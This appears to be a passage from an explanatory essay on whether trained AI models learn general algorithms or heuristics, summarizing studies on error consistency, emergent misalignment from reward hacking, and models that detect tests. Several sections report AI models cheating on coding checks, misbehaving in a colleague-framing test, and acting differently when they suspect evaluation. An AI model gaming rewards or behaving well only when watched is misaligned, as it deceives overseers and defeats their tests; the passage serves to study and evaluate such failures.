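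The best objection is that search and a stable objective may not always occur together. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to expect coherent objectives, but acknowledge in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. The CoinRun agent had a consistent aim, but Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. The Sokoban network plans internally, but researchers have not described a separate objective in it that scores complete plans.

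Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed to explain human values, suggests that a network need not have a single objective. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, describes values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards. When someone enjoys seeing a friend smile, for example, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend. This creates a shard that becomes active in similar situations. A network that learned this way would have many drives, each tied to certain contexts.

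ErisApprentice (2024) objects in *Shard Theory* that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make human value learning less local. For instance, a person who adopts a general principle can apply it in situations where no reward has ever shaped their response. A language model might do something similar with a principle it learned from text. The theory is also hard to test unless someone specifies in advance which contexts activate which drives, because a long enough list of drives could fit almost any behaviour.

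The maze agents of Brown and Young offer some support for both answers. Their choices were consistent enough to summarize with one score per object, as if each agent had a single objective. But the scores reflected separate preferences for colours and shapes that had built up during training. Neither finding shows that the agents search.

Having one objective also doesn't imply having a general algorithm, or vice versa. A mesa-optimizer could search with crude heuristics, and a network with many drives could use an exact route-finding algorithm to satisfy whichever drive is active.

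### Are errors systematic or random?

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested whether models fail the same way each time, as a system pursuing the wrong goal might, or in different ways. They sampled at least 30 answers to most questions and split the error into bias, which is the error of the model's average answer, and variance, which is how much individual answers differ from that average. They call the share of the error due to variance "error-incoherence".

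The table shows the calculation for three models that answer one question with four options, using squared distance to measure error. (The main results in the paper use a different measure, but Hägele and colleagues found the same general patterns with this one.)

| Model's answers | Bias squared | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
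| Right 40% of the time, each wrong option 20% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Right 90% of the time, the same wrong option 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety, variance made up a larger share of the error when a task involved more reasoning or actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter responses to the same question. The longer ones were less consistent, although accuracy was similar.

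In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but equally or slightly less consistent on the hardest ones. Averaging several responses reduced variance without affecting bias, as theory predicts. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

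The forum user RobertM disputes this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, partly because the measure is only a share of the error. A model that almost never errs can therefore have high error-incoherence and still pursue a goal very effectively. A related problem is that the model in the last row of the table gets the highest score even though its errors are all exactly the same. A reply under the post, apparently from the paper's research team, agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment.

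*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* raises a different problem with comparing long and short responses. For many questions, a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the answer options, while longer arguments can support more. Long responses would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of which model answered.

Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that optimizers are unlikely to arise without considerable effort, because they make up a vanishingly small part of all possible dynamical systems (systems whose state changes step by step). RobertM responds with an answer from Claude Opus 4.5, which points out that systems that write grammatical English are also vanishingly rare. Training doesn't pick systems at random, so a system's rarity is weak evidence about whether training will produce it.

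The study can't distinguish a general algorithm from a collection of heuristics. A model would have high variance if it ran a general algorithm but made random slips, or if it used different heuristics on different attempts. Bias would result from a fixed heuristic or from a general algorithm with one wrong rule. A more informative test would be to change only irrelevant details and see whether the model gets the same questions wrong.

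### When cheating spreads

Other researchers have studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its environment to earn a reward without doing the task. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments later misbehaved in unrelated tests. This is hard to explain if the models had learned only a few tricks for particular checkers.

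Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models. They used programming problems with three known ways to cheat. They described these in some models' prompts and trained other models beforehand on about 70,000 artificial documents about them. Most models learned to cheat in most settings, but misbehaviour beyond cheating was inconsistent. One of the worst, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, misbehaved in 65% of trials of a test about framing a colleague but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a standard set of questions. A comparison model that couldn't cheat during training also became slightly more likely to misbehave, which makes the increase in the cheating models less certain.

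Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found even less spread from cheating to wider misconduct. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a more varied set of coding environments, without telling them how to cheat. Both models also cheated more often in new environments, but they scored near zero on tests of wider misconduct, except one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training.

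The cheating spread unevenly. In environments unlike those in training, the models often tried the first trick they thought of and then gave up. Yudelson and Ivanov infer that the models had learned a "toolkit" of strategies, because a general drive to seek reward should have produced fairly even gains wherever a reward could be exploited. They caution that they may not have trained the models enough. In contrast, IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that exploitative skills transferred to new tasks and to other models.

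Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model memorizes the tricks when there are only a few but learns to seek reward in general when there are many, which might also cause more misconduct. Yudelson and Ivanov used more kinds of trick but found less misconduct. However, the two studies also differed in their models, their training methods and the information their models had about cheating, so comparing them doesn't reliably test the suggestion.

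None of these studies settles whether RL produces general algorithms. If cheating on code leads to sabotage elsewhere, the model has learned something broader than a trick for one checker, but not necessarily a procedure for finding rewards. Golechha and colleagues propose that a model starts by doing bad things and comes to act as a bad model in general. A role learned in pre-training could affect many answers without any search for ways to get reward. When misconduct earns no reward, this explanation fits better than a drive for reward does.

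### Why neither answer is simply safer

A general algorithm makes a system's skill more predictable, but it also lets the system pursue a wrong aim more effectively. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions and estimating how good those results are. Better predictions would usually make the system more competent, including at achieving the wrong results if its estimates of what is good are wrong. A CoinRun agent that was better at avoiding enemies would still miss the coin, and would reach the end of the level more reliably.

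A system that relies on heuristics may be too unreliable to pursue a bad aim across many unfamiliar situations. But it can also fail without warning at a task it has always done well. More practice on familiar cases may make the user more confident without making the system more reliable in new ones. The greatest risk may come from a system with general skills and an aim that depends on surface features, because it would competently pursue whichever aim the situation triggers.

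One such feature is whether a situation looks like a test. Barzdukas and colleagues point to extensive evidence that leading models can tell artificial tests from real use. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, even passing a very large number of tests may reveal little about how it behaves in ordinary use.

The experiments with labelled questions show how this could happen. Barzdukas and colleagues extended their method to six labels and built a model that, after RL on questions with any three, refused questions with the other three. They suggest that a deceptive model could similarly get better at recognizing training tasks during training, and so become more confident that other tasks are real. The labels are artificial, and the researchers deliberately taught the model its roles, so the experiment shows only that the failure is possible.

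Golechha and colleagues found a weak sign of the same problem in a model that had learned to cheat. Telling the model it was being evaluated reduced misconduct more than telling it to act ethically did. They tested this on only two models and are not confident in the effect.

### What an evaluator should vary

Rewording a question tests whether a model depends on particular phrases, but leaves most other possible cues in place. Evaluators should also vary the structure of the problem, especially anything that always accompanied the right answer in training. Moving the coin, shuffling the options and swapping the labels all exposed rules that ordinary tests had missed. Changing one feature at a time shows which one the model relies on.

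Evaluators should test length separately, using problems well beyond the range seen in training. Some of these problems should start from a correct halfway point, and evaluators should vary input size separately from the number of steps.

Changing the rules of a problem tests whether a model works from the problem it has been given or from one it remembers. For example, the prompt can give a king a different value in a card game, and the evaluator can check whether the model uses that value throughout. The test should include some problems whose answers stay the same under the new rule and some whose answers change, so that a model that ignores the rule gets only the second kind wrong.

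To test strategy, the evaluator can tell the model to use a different method, or set a task where its usual method won't work. This helps show whether the model lacks a method or has it but doesn't choose it. Tests should also vary how much a task looks like an evaluation, for instance by mixing in material from real use.

This variety loosens the statistical bound on failures. If an evaluator divides 1,000 tests equally among ten kinds of problem and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for each kind is about 3% rather than 0.3%. But this bound applies to each kind separately, including any that would rarely appear in 1,000 tests drawn from familiar cases.
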